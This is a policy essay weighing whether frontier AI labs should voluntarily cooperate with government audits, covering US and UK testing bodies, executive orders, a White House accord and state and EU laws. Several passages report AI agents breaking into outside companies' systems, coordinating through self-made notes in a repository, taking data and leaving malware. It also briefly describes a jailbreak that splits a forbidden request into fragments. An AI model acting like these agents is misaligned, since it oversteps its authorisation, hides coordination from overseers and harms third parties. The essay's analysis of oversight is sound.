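# Whether AI Labs Should Voluntarily Cooperate with Government Audits

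## What a government audit of frontier AI is, and which parts are voluntary

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A few companies build them, most of them American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments want to examine these models because a system that can repair software can usually attack it too, and because officials worry that the models' general abilities could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Since 2024, public bodies in the United States and Britain have tested some models before release, mostly because the developers allowed it.

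People disagree about whether a developer should open its work to government testers before the law requires it. Some think early cooperation makes everyone safer with little burden on the company. Others think voluntary checks give false comfort and want them to be mandatory, and some don't want the government to be the auditor at all. To make the dispute easier to follow, this section begins with what governments examine today and on what authority.

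### Audits, evaluations and inspections

In an audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check a developer's models, safeguards or practices against a standard or a claim. An evaluation is a narrower test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a web browser. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the result with a standard or a claim, such as a company's published promise to add safeguards above a certain level of skill. In an inspection, an official examines premises, records or equipment, usually with a legal right to enter and to demand records or equipment. Officials inspect nuclear plants and drug factories, but generally not American AI laboratories.

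An audit is government-led when a public body sets its scope, staffs it and reaches its conclusions. A third-party auditor is a private organisation, independent of the developer, that does the same job. American policy in 2026 has used both, which is one reason the term "government audit" can mislead when used loosely.

Audits also differ in whether they examine a model or a company. A model audit covers one version of one system, and its findings become outdated when the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools. A company audit covers how well the developer protects its models from theft, whether its monitoring works, and whether managers act on warnings from staff. Good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the other. Governments have so far mostly tested models.

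Most of that work is pre-deployment testing, which evaluates a model before its release. But developers often use a new model internally well before anyone outside the company can, and it can cause harm during that time. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) linked the hacks in part to an unreleased model. It also relayed an account by OpenAI's researchers, who traced the episode to early May, when agents struggling with assigned security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. A government test in the last weeks before launch would probably have come too late to prevent this.

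### Levels of access

The access a developer grants heavily affects what a tester can learn. With black-box access, the tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Access between these two levels can include seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

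White-box access lets a tester retrain the model slightly to find abilities hidden by its refusals, or look for internal signs that it distinguishes a test from real use. It also increases the risk of theft because more people can get near the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret and let anyone who copies them run the model.

Black-box access varies. A publicly available model usually refuses to help with an attack on a power grid, so a tester who has only that version learns how well it refuses but much less about its underlying ability. Developers therefore sometimes supply a version with weaker safeguards, though how often is less clear. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* says this happens "frequently" in the American programme, while SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026)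 says it happens "sometimes".

None of this helps with a company audit. The auditor needs documents, logs and conversations with staff to find out, for example, whether an executive ignored a memo.

### The public bodies

In the United States, a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does the testing. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In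 November 2026 it had no permanent leader.

CAISI cannot compel a developer to do anything. The Next Web explains that it has no subpoena power and cannot seek an injunction or block a release. It relies on developers' agreement for access to their models, but by May 2026 it had still completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had never released.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more money but is in a similar legal position, as it too tests frontier models by agreement with developers. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its access to models can be extensive. In evaluations in July 2026, according to Nolan, the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a live internet connection and switched off important cyber-safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop a model from assisting with attacks.

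The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception because it has statutory powers. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and, in some circumstances, access to the model itself.

### Promises and agreements, 2023 to May 2026

The American arrangements began in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts, and share information about risks with governments. They did not promise to give any agency a model to test. Whether companies have kept such promises affects the case for making cooperation mandatory.

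In October 2023, President Biden added a compulsory element with Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not cover other frontier companies and, the Congressional Research Service notes, had no provision for telling the public about the testing.

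Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. Meta was not among the five companies. The immediate cause of these agreements was Anthropic's Mythos, a model announced in April that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The Next Web describes the arrangements as voluntary commitments rather than contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time.

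### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has a 30-day review window. A draft that Politico published in May had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* quotes a consultant's account that Trump put off signing that draft after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

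Summaries of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) often contain errors. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

One is a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model crosses the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was alarmingly good at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Crossing the threshold means that the government would like to see the model early, not that the model has failed.

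The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

Most of the errors concern the timing of that access. The order provides for access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Public release may come much later. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 May, the government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest, about three months before the public release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the access as up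 to thirty days "before release", and Nolan uses much the same shorthand. Readers can interpret that wording correctly only if they already know which release it refers to. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the terms. The timing is unclear if a developer plans no partner release.

In return, the order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" and to limits on use and disclosure. But under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its staff. A developer whose secrets leaked from a government system could not sue under the order, though it might have a claim under a separate agreement or another law.

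Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite the order as its authority for a licensing scheme. The clause does not stop Congress from creating one, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws.

The text omits some of what one would expect in an audit. It does not specify whether testers get black-box or white-box access, require them to write a report, or attach any consequence to a bad result. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find anything.

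Officials completed the framework in August 2026 but have not published it, so its terms are known only from press reports. According to Nolan, it applies to state-of-the-art, closed-source models that present national security risks, and officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. It appears not to cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the model is reportedly to be kept in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, with limits on use by the developer's own employees. If the report of those limits is right, the framework covers internal use, at least for a few weeks, while the order's text does not.

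### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of the others use. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces much of the wording. Each company is to put in place four layers of control:

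- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

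Under the Accord, companies hire an external auditor to examine their controls. The auditor need not be a public body, and the government need not take part. This is close to the reverse of Executive Order 14409, under which government staff evaluate a model's cyber skills and nobody examines the company. Neither amounts to a government-led audit in the full sense defined above, although CAISSI's tests come closest. Trump's remarks suggest that this was deliberate. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes him telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

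Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it names no penalty, and Duball found the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Accord may also have changed little immediately, because the companies already followed several of the practices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

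The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The commitments remain voluntary. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

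The arrangements do not all have the same members. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in May.

### What the law already requires

Congress has not made any of this compulsory, though bills are pending. Three states and the European Union have laws that apply to frontier developers.

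| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of large developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration has opened | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
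| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Broadly similar to the other two states | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties apply from August 2025; Commission can enforce from August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | AI Office can evaluate models itself |

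The California and New York laws work mainly through disclosure. A developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risks and tell the state when something goes seriously wrong. In New York, developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). California also requires large developers to regularly send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house. This does not give the state a right to test the models. Much depends on how officials carry out the law, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices to have effects across the United States and abroad.

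*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Like the Accord, the law relies on an auditor from outside the company rather than government testers. Unlike the Accord, it makes the audits mandatory, starting in 2028.

The EU AI Act seems to be the only one of the four under which a public body can test a frontier model without the developer's consent. Its stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model itself, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office. If the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if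 the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through the model's ordinary interface or by further technical means, including the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

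Developers can show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined but is still subject to the Act. The duties apply only to models that a company places on the European market, so a model that a developer keeps entirely for its own use, as OpenAI was doing when its agents began leaving each other notes, may well fall outside them.

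## The case for submitting before the law requires it

Supporters of early cooperation argue that a frontier developer should open its work to government testers now because it may be building something that could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk. The developer has an incentive to judge its own work safe, while governments answer to the public and hold intelligence about attackers and weapons that no company has. Supporters also argue that laws come long after the capabilities they address, and that a few weeks of testing is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

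Each step of this argument is open to dispute. Its conclusion applies only where the risk is real and the testers are competent and work under sensible terms, so a company could accept every step and still have grounds to refuse a particular agency.

### People who never agreed to the risk

AI models can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who buys a chainsaw accepts some danger in return for using it, but a hospital that loses its records to a hacker using an AI model may never have bought anything from the model's developer. Similarly, Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026.

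Companies often expose strangers to risk, and courts make them pay for the harm afterwards. That remedy works when the victim can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay. Thornton, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford warned in *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), a submission to the US government, that for many AI harms it may be difficult even to establish standing to sue. No company could afford to compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic.

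People who never consented to the risks of a new model can also benefit from it, for example when it repairs a hospital's software, and delaying its release delays those benefits. So their lack of consent is a reason for the developer to take care, but it doesn't determine who should check the developer's work.

### When is the risk real?

The argument for submitting early holds only for systems that pose a real risk of serious harm, so a company need not submit a spell-checker to the intelligence services. Someone has to decide which systems pose that risk.

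The reasoning is nearly circular if the developer decides whether its own model poses a real risk. Supporters of early submission distrust a company's judgement that its model is safe, but a company that makes that judgement will also conclude that it has no duty to submit. The duty would then bind only the developers who are already worried about their models, and they probably need it least.

Deciding to check whether a model is dangerous requires much weaker evidence than concluding that it is, just as a doctor can order a scan on a suspicion. The decision to check a model can also rest on facts that a company cannot easily distort.

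Several tests of this kind have been proposed. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for any company that trains models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An outsider can check much of this without access to a model. But the test is crude, because it covers a large company's harmless models and misses a dangerous one from a small company. Anthropic also concedes that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

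Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls computation a poor measure of risk. Google would use a threshold of 10^26 operations only until a standards body replaced it with a test of capability, such as whether the model can give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a test comes closer to measuring what matters, but a capable model will look harmless if the developer runs the test half-heartedly.

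Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides instead of the company, but only for cyber capabilities and only if the company comes forward. The government's decision may not be neutral either, since the threshold is secret and officials have their own reasons to set it too low or too high.

The most workable answer seems to be for the developer to agree, before training begins, to submit any model that exceeds a stated amount of computation, beats its predecessor by a stated margin on agreed tests, or requires stronger safeguards under the company's own published framework. It also agrees to submit a model when the government gives a reason for asking, since officials may have intelligence that the company lacks. The company still has a say in the triggers, but only before it knows which models they will cover and how much revenue depends on their release. The triggers should be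 low, because a missed danger may be irreversible, while a false alarm means a delay of a few weeks.

Anthropic's Mythos shows why it helps to have evidence from outside the lab as well as from the lab itself. The company held the model back from general release because of its hacking skills, and some people dismissed this as publicity. Ball and Frazier (2026) report in *Kicking the Tires* that UK AISI tested Mythos and found it could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person about 20 hours. A lab can have reasons to exaggerate a danger or to play it down, and an outside test can correct either.

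### What a government adds

A developer earns money when it releases a model and falls behind competitors when it waits. Thornton and colleagues argue that this conflict with the public interest makes internal checks necessary but insufficient, and Anthropic agrees that "self-assessment is not enough". Developers also have a reason to be careful, since a company that the public blamed for a disaster would suffer badly. The case for outside review is still clear, but a private auditor could also provide it, so the case for government testing needs a further argument.

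Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence that governments know things labs do not. Anthropic explains in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that the information is so sensitive that a private company would find it hard to assess the risk alone. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, to test its models and then to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

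In preliminary testing the classifier was right 96% of the time, but when dangerous conversations are rare, most of those it flags could still be harmless. If it misjudged 4% of harmless conversations, it would wrongly flag about 4,000 in every 100,000, perhaps to find one dangerous one. Without the government's help, though, the company would have had much less basis for deciding which conversations to worry about.

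Microsoft claims in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with. CAISI can draw on that expertise. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, evaluators from across the government may take part in testing, and the agreements allow for work in classified environments.

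The claim weakens as the subject moves away from weapons and espionage. OpenAI observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates the development of AI. On that subject, government testers would mostly be learning from the labs, which may still be worthwhile. Britain's AI Security Institute says it works with developers both to help them secure their systems and to help governments understand the risks.

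Another advantage of government audits is public authority. A government can warn hospitals, brief its allies and propose laws, and voters can remove it. That authority is incomplete in a voluntary arrangement, however, because Congress has not directed CAISI to make any decisions. The centre is also exposed to politics. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had begun answering informally to a White House office.

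### The wait for legislation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The American record mostly supports him, since Congress has passed no frontier safety law and the audits Illinois requires will not start until 2028.

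The laws that do pass may also be modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules and company policies, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. A lab that waits for the law may therefore be waiting for a rule that copies what labs already do. If so, voluntary cooperation both fills the gap before a law passes and helps shape that law, because legislators start from labs' existing practices, good or bad.

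Ball and Frazier think a president probably could not simply order the testing. The most plausible legal basis is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used for his reporting requirement. The Act lets the president direct companies to give priority to defence contracts, lets him encourage production of critical goods, and lets the government gather information about the country's industrial base. Ball and Frazier argue that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly under any of these powers. If they are right, the only quick way to get models tested is for labs to volunteer.

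### What a few weeks cost

The claim that testing is cheap can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the model, released as planned, would cause a serious harm of size *H*. Let *r* be the probability that testing would lead someone to prevent that harm. On the other side, let *C* be the cost of the delay and the staff time, and let *q* be the probability that testing leads to a leak or theft, with a loss of size *L*. Submission is then worthwhile for society when

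*p × r × H > C + q × L*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delay costs $200 million, the harm would cost $50 billion, and testing has a 50% chance of leading someone to prevent it. Leaving leaks aside, submitting is worth the cost if the chance of the harm is above 0.8%. If testing has only a 5% chance of preventing the harm, the threshold rises to 8%. So whether testing is worth the cost depends on how good the testers are as well as on how long they take. If stolen weights could also cause $50 billion of damage, even a 0.2% chance that testing leads to a theft adds $100 million to the expected cost.

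Most of *H* falls on strangers, while the developer bears nearly all of *C*, including any ground it loses to rivals who skip the testing. So a company that counted only its own gains and losses might refuse a test that was well worth running. The case is therefore partly moral, though its supporters also look for selfish reasons to cooperate.

### Who makes the case, and what they stand to gain

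Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, appeal to labs' self-interest more than most. No lab wants to read that it bypassed federal testing and that cyberattacks then spread. They also imagine a lab releasing a model with strong hacking skills days before an election, and losing candidates blaming it for the result.

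Ball and Frazier's proposal uses only existing agencies and powers. A lab gives CAISI a model with new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI concludes that the model would expose important systems to attack, it tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks. CISA's director then decides whether a significant incident is likely to occur imminently. If so, the director can draw on a federal fund to help public and private bodies find weaknesses, hunt for intruders and protect their networks. The lab need not change the model, because the benefit comes from giving defenders a head start. It seems uncertain whether the law would treat a planned product release as the source of an imminent incident, but Ball and Frazier think that mass release of a model with strong hacking skills would probably qualify.

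They end by recommending a voluntary framework as most likely to "keep a mandatory one off the table". Yet a day earlier, Ball and the former Biden adviser Ben Buchanan had called in *The New York Times* for mandatory safety audits, according to AI Law Wiki's *Google MS xAI CAISI Early Model Access* (2026). The two positions can be reconciled if testing stays voluntary while Congress works on compulsory audits of a different kind. Ball later proposed that private auditors do that work.

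OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The company argues that governments must ultimately set the rules because private companies should not make such decisions alone. It proposes that Congress first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had the capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

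CAISI would recommend fixes but could not block a release, and if CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) includes the objection that most of what this system needs does not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. That objection counts more against the blueprint's timetable than against early submission, which is already happening on a smaller scale.

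OpenAI would gain commercially from parts of its plan. A federal law would override state laws on frontier safety, leaving the company with one set of rules. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation, which would favour companies already used to testing. But OpenAI also opposes blanket safe harbours, which goes against its own interest because a company that followed the rules could still face liability for severe harm.

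Anthropic goes further on enforcement. It wants the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, although its framework leaves open how. Anthropic says it already submits its systems to CAISI and UK AISI before deployment. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the proposal, and a reputation for safety could help with investors and customers. But the proposal would also leave state laws in place unless Congress passed strong rules, which is not the cheapest outcome for a developer.

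Google supports early government access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security. For other oversight, it prefers a new regulatory body supervised by a federal agency. Google and other companies in the industry would fund this body and have representatives on its board. Microsoft, which sells AI to other businesses, presents testing as a way to build public trust in AI systems.

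This suggests giving more weight to the parts of the companies' proposals that would burden the companies themselves, though it doesn't show that the companies are wrong.

### Terms a cooperating lab should seek

A lab that volunteers for an audit can negotiate its terms, which affect whether the testing is worth doing. The lab should want a fixed scope that names the risks, the model versions and the question the testers are to answer. Otherwise, a review of hacking skills could expand into a general study of the company's methods. Google would restrict auditors to standardised sets of documents, such as the model summaries that companies publish. That protects trade secrets but goes too far, because an auditor who reads only what a developer chose to write cannot learn much that the developer missed.

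A time limit keeps a voluntary review from becoming de facto licensing, in which no law requires approval but a lab is afraid to release a model without it. OpenAI's rule that a lab may proceed if the agency is late does this, but if the agency is understaffed, its delays could amount to automatic clearance. A fair time limit starts running when the testers have working access and stops if the developer fails to supply something it promised.

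Confidentiality matters because Executive Order 14409 gives a developer no right to sue if its secrets leak. Ball and Frazier want CISA to handle information about models as carefully as it handles private researchers' reports of software flaws. Anthropic would forbid evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, and would require anyone with privileged access to maintain security that matches the danger. A lab should write such duties into the audit agreement.

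The testers should have access to the safeguards as well as the model, so that they can see how much of the model's underlying ability an attacker could still use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such an arrangement. The company gave government testers model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with early safeguards, internal documents and the scores its classifiers gave each attempt. The testers could see which attacks came close to working and refine them, so they spent less time guessing.

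A lab also needs a way to contest findings. Google would let companies address problems before an auditor finalises the report, and Anthropic would let them challenge an agency's penalties through a fast court process. A voluntary review imposes no penalties, so disputes will mostly be about facts. The lab should have the right to reply in writing and ask for a second opinion. Fixing a flaw should not erase the finding, because the public has an interest in knowing the flaw existed.

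That is one reason to publish a short summary, which can state what the testers examined, for how long, what they broadly concluded and where the lab disagreed, without giving attackers instructions. Google would keep final audit reports confidential, while Anthropic would leave evaluators mostly free to publish their views. The American programme does not even publish its rules, which officials share only with selected companies, according to Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

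The agreement should also last longer than one release. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* provides for priority technical access to the company's frontier models. The agreement is voluntary and runs for 36 months, according to Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation*. A longer agreement helps testers get to know the systems, and a notice period would stop a company from leaving right after a bad result.

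### A model that might help someone make a biological weapon

Suppose a developer finishes training a model, and its own biologists find it much better than its predecessor at solving laboratory problems in virology. They do not know whether it could help someone make a weapon. The executive order does not cover biology, so the developer turns to the testing agreement it signed with CAISI a year earlier, which applies to any model that gains at least 10 points on a set of biology tests. This model has gained 14.

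The agreement limits the review to whether the model gives a person with some laboratory training much more help in making a dangerous pathogen than the internet and existing models already do. The testers have 30 days, starting when every version of the model works in the testing environment. The weights stay on the developer's secured machines.

For the first two weeks, the testers use a version without safeguards. Government biologists with security clearances compare its answers with classified knowledge about what has obstructed past weapons programmes, a comparison the developer's staff cannot make. The testers also recruit 40 people with similar training and set them harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as weapons work. Half can use the model and half only a search engine, and specialists mark the results without knowing who used the model. Suppose 11 of the 20 with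 the model succeed, against 4 of the 20 without it. That gap would be worrying, though with such small groups, chance could explain part of it.

Over the next ten days, the testers try to extract the same help from the version meant for the public. They succeed by breaking a forbidden request into harmless-looking fragments, a type of attack that government testers have used against Anthropic's real safeguards. They tell the developer exactly how they did it but do not publish the method.

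The developer has the last six days to reply. It objects that some of the successful participants relied on facts from a standard textbook. A biologist whom both sides named in the agreement regrades the disputed work and reduces the number of successes from 11 to 9. The gap in the experiment now looks less certain, but nobody disputes that the safeguards failed.

The developer has no legal duty to wait, but in the agreement it promised either to delay general release for up to two more weeks while the testers tried its repairs, or to explain publicly why it went ahead. It repairs the safeguards, the testers can no longer get past them, and it releases the model. A two-page summary records the testers' access, the broad results, the dispute over marking, and that the safeguards failed at first but held after the repairs. Only officials with clearance receive the sensitive biological details.

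Even this careful agreement has gaps. A month of testing cannot show that no one will ever defeat the repaired safeguards, so the testers should return after major changes. The developer's staff may also have used the unprotected model for months already, so the same trigger would have to apply before wide internal use to cover that period.

### Who chooses the overseer?

One objection is that the executives of AI companies are unelected and should not choose who oversees them. Thornton and colleagues argue that a company should not have exclusive control over whether an audit happens, who carries it out, what it covers, what the auditor sees or what becomes public. Under a voluntary system, executives keep at least the power to refuse an audit.

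Events in 2026 bore out this worry, as Britain's access to new models depended on what a foreign company and a foreign government wanted. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without prior testing by UK AISI, so the institute's findings could not change the safeguards before launch. The choice may not have been entirely Anthropic's. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays an October newspaper report that the Trump administration had asked developers not to give the British institute new models before release, but had since changed its mind.

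But if a lab refuses to cooperate, its executives are still making the choice, and they are left overseeing themselves. When a lab submits a model to CAISI, its executives decide whether to take part, but they do not appoint the testers, pay them or write their conclusions. They can give up more control by letting the agency set the scope within the agreed risks and by offering the model to more than one government. To discourage "evaluator shopping", where companies look for the most lenient assessor, Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate private evaluators and assign the top-rated ones at random. A lab could accept the same method for choosing the expert who settles disputes.

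Executives could still withdraw from testing at the end of the notice period, and only legislation can remove that power. This is a good reason to support a law, but a much weaker reason to oppose voluntary testing in the meantime, unless that testing makes the law less likely to pass.

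## The case that only compulsory audits will do

Some people who want outsiders to test AI models think voluntary testing fails when it matters most. Testing a harmless model delays its developer by a few weeks at most and brings some good publicity. But if a developer's staff have found something alarming while a rival is preparing a release, the developer has good reason to decline the test, limit what the testers examine, or release the model regardless of the results. The American agreements allow all of this. Lawmakers who see testing under way may also decide they don't need to act.

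### Who drops out

Suppose ten companies each finish a model, and two of the companies learn from their own tests that their models are dangerous. If those two skip the government's tests, officials will examine only the eight harmless models and truthfully report that every model they tested was safe, just as they would if no dangerous models existed.

But the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate 1981 papers, that sellers will often disclose even bad news without being forced to. The company with the best results publishes them. Buyers then assume that the silent companies are worse than average, which gives the next-best company a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst company is silent and buyers can infer that it is the worst. If AI testing worked like this, a voluntary scheme would reveal almost as much as a compulsory one.

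The result depends on conditions that the American programme mostly lacks. Outsiders must know who declined and trust the test results, and testing must be cheap enough that companies can't use cost as an excuse. Outsiders know which companies have signed agreements, but generally not which models the companies submitted or what the testers found. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects that the public cannot judge the benchmarks the companies are meeting, because officials publish neither the framework under Executive Order 14409 nor their evaluations. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that prominent organisations from the left and the right asked the administration to release the framework in September 2026. Secrecy protects details that would help attackers, but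 it also means that a company loses little by refusing.

Ibrahim objects more to the tests being secret than to their being voluntary, and a law could require tests while keeping the results just as secret. A mandate would therefore address her complaint only if it also required some of the results to be published.

The case for a mandate holds even if every company acts in good faith. Four leading companies might each be willing to spend an extra month on testing if the other three did the same, because then none would lose customers to the others. Without a law, each would have to guess what its rivals will do, and a company that waited alone would lose a month of sales. All four might then release early even though they would have preferred to wait together. A law would remove the guesswork for the companies it covers, though a foreign developer that sells nothing in the United States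 could still release early.

In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, a Tech Policy Press essay published a month before the executive order, Hatheway (2026) argues that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. She also doubts CAISI's independence, since it works by agreement with developers and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She proposes a network of testing institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding. These institutes would depend less on the labs, but they would still need the labs' permission to examine an unreleased model unless a law gave them access.

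The public knows about the break-ins of summer 2026 only because the companies chose to reveal them, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched its own records and found three earlier break-ins by its models at other firms. These became possible when a contractor mistakenly gave a test environment internet access. The models had taken data from one firm and left malware in the systems of another. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the kind of private verifier he and Hadfield recommend, so he has a stake in the answer.

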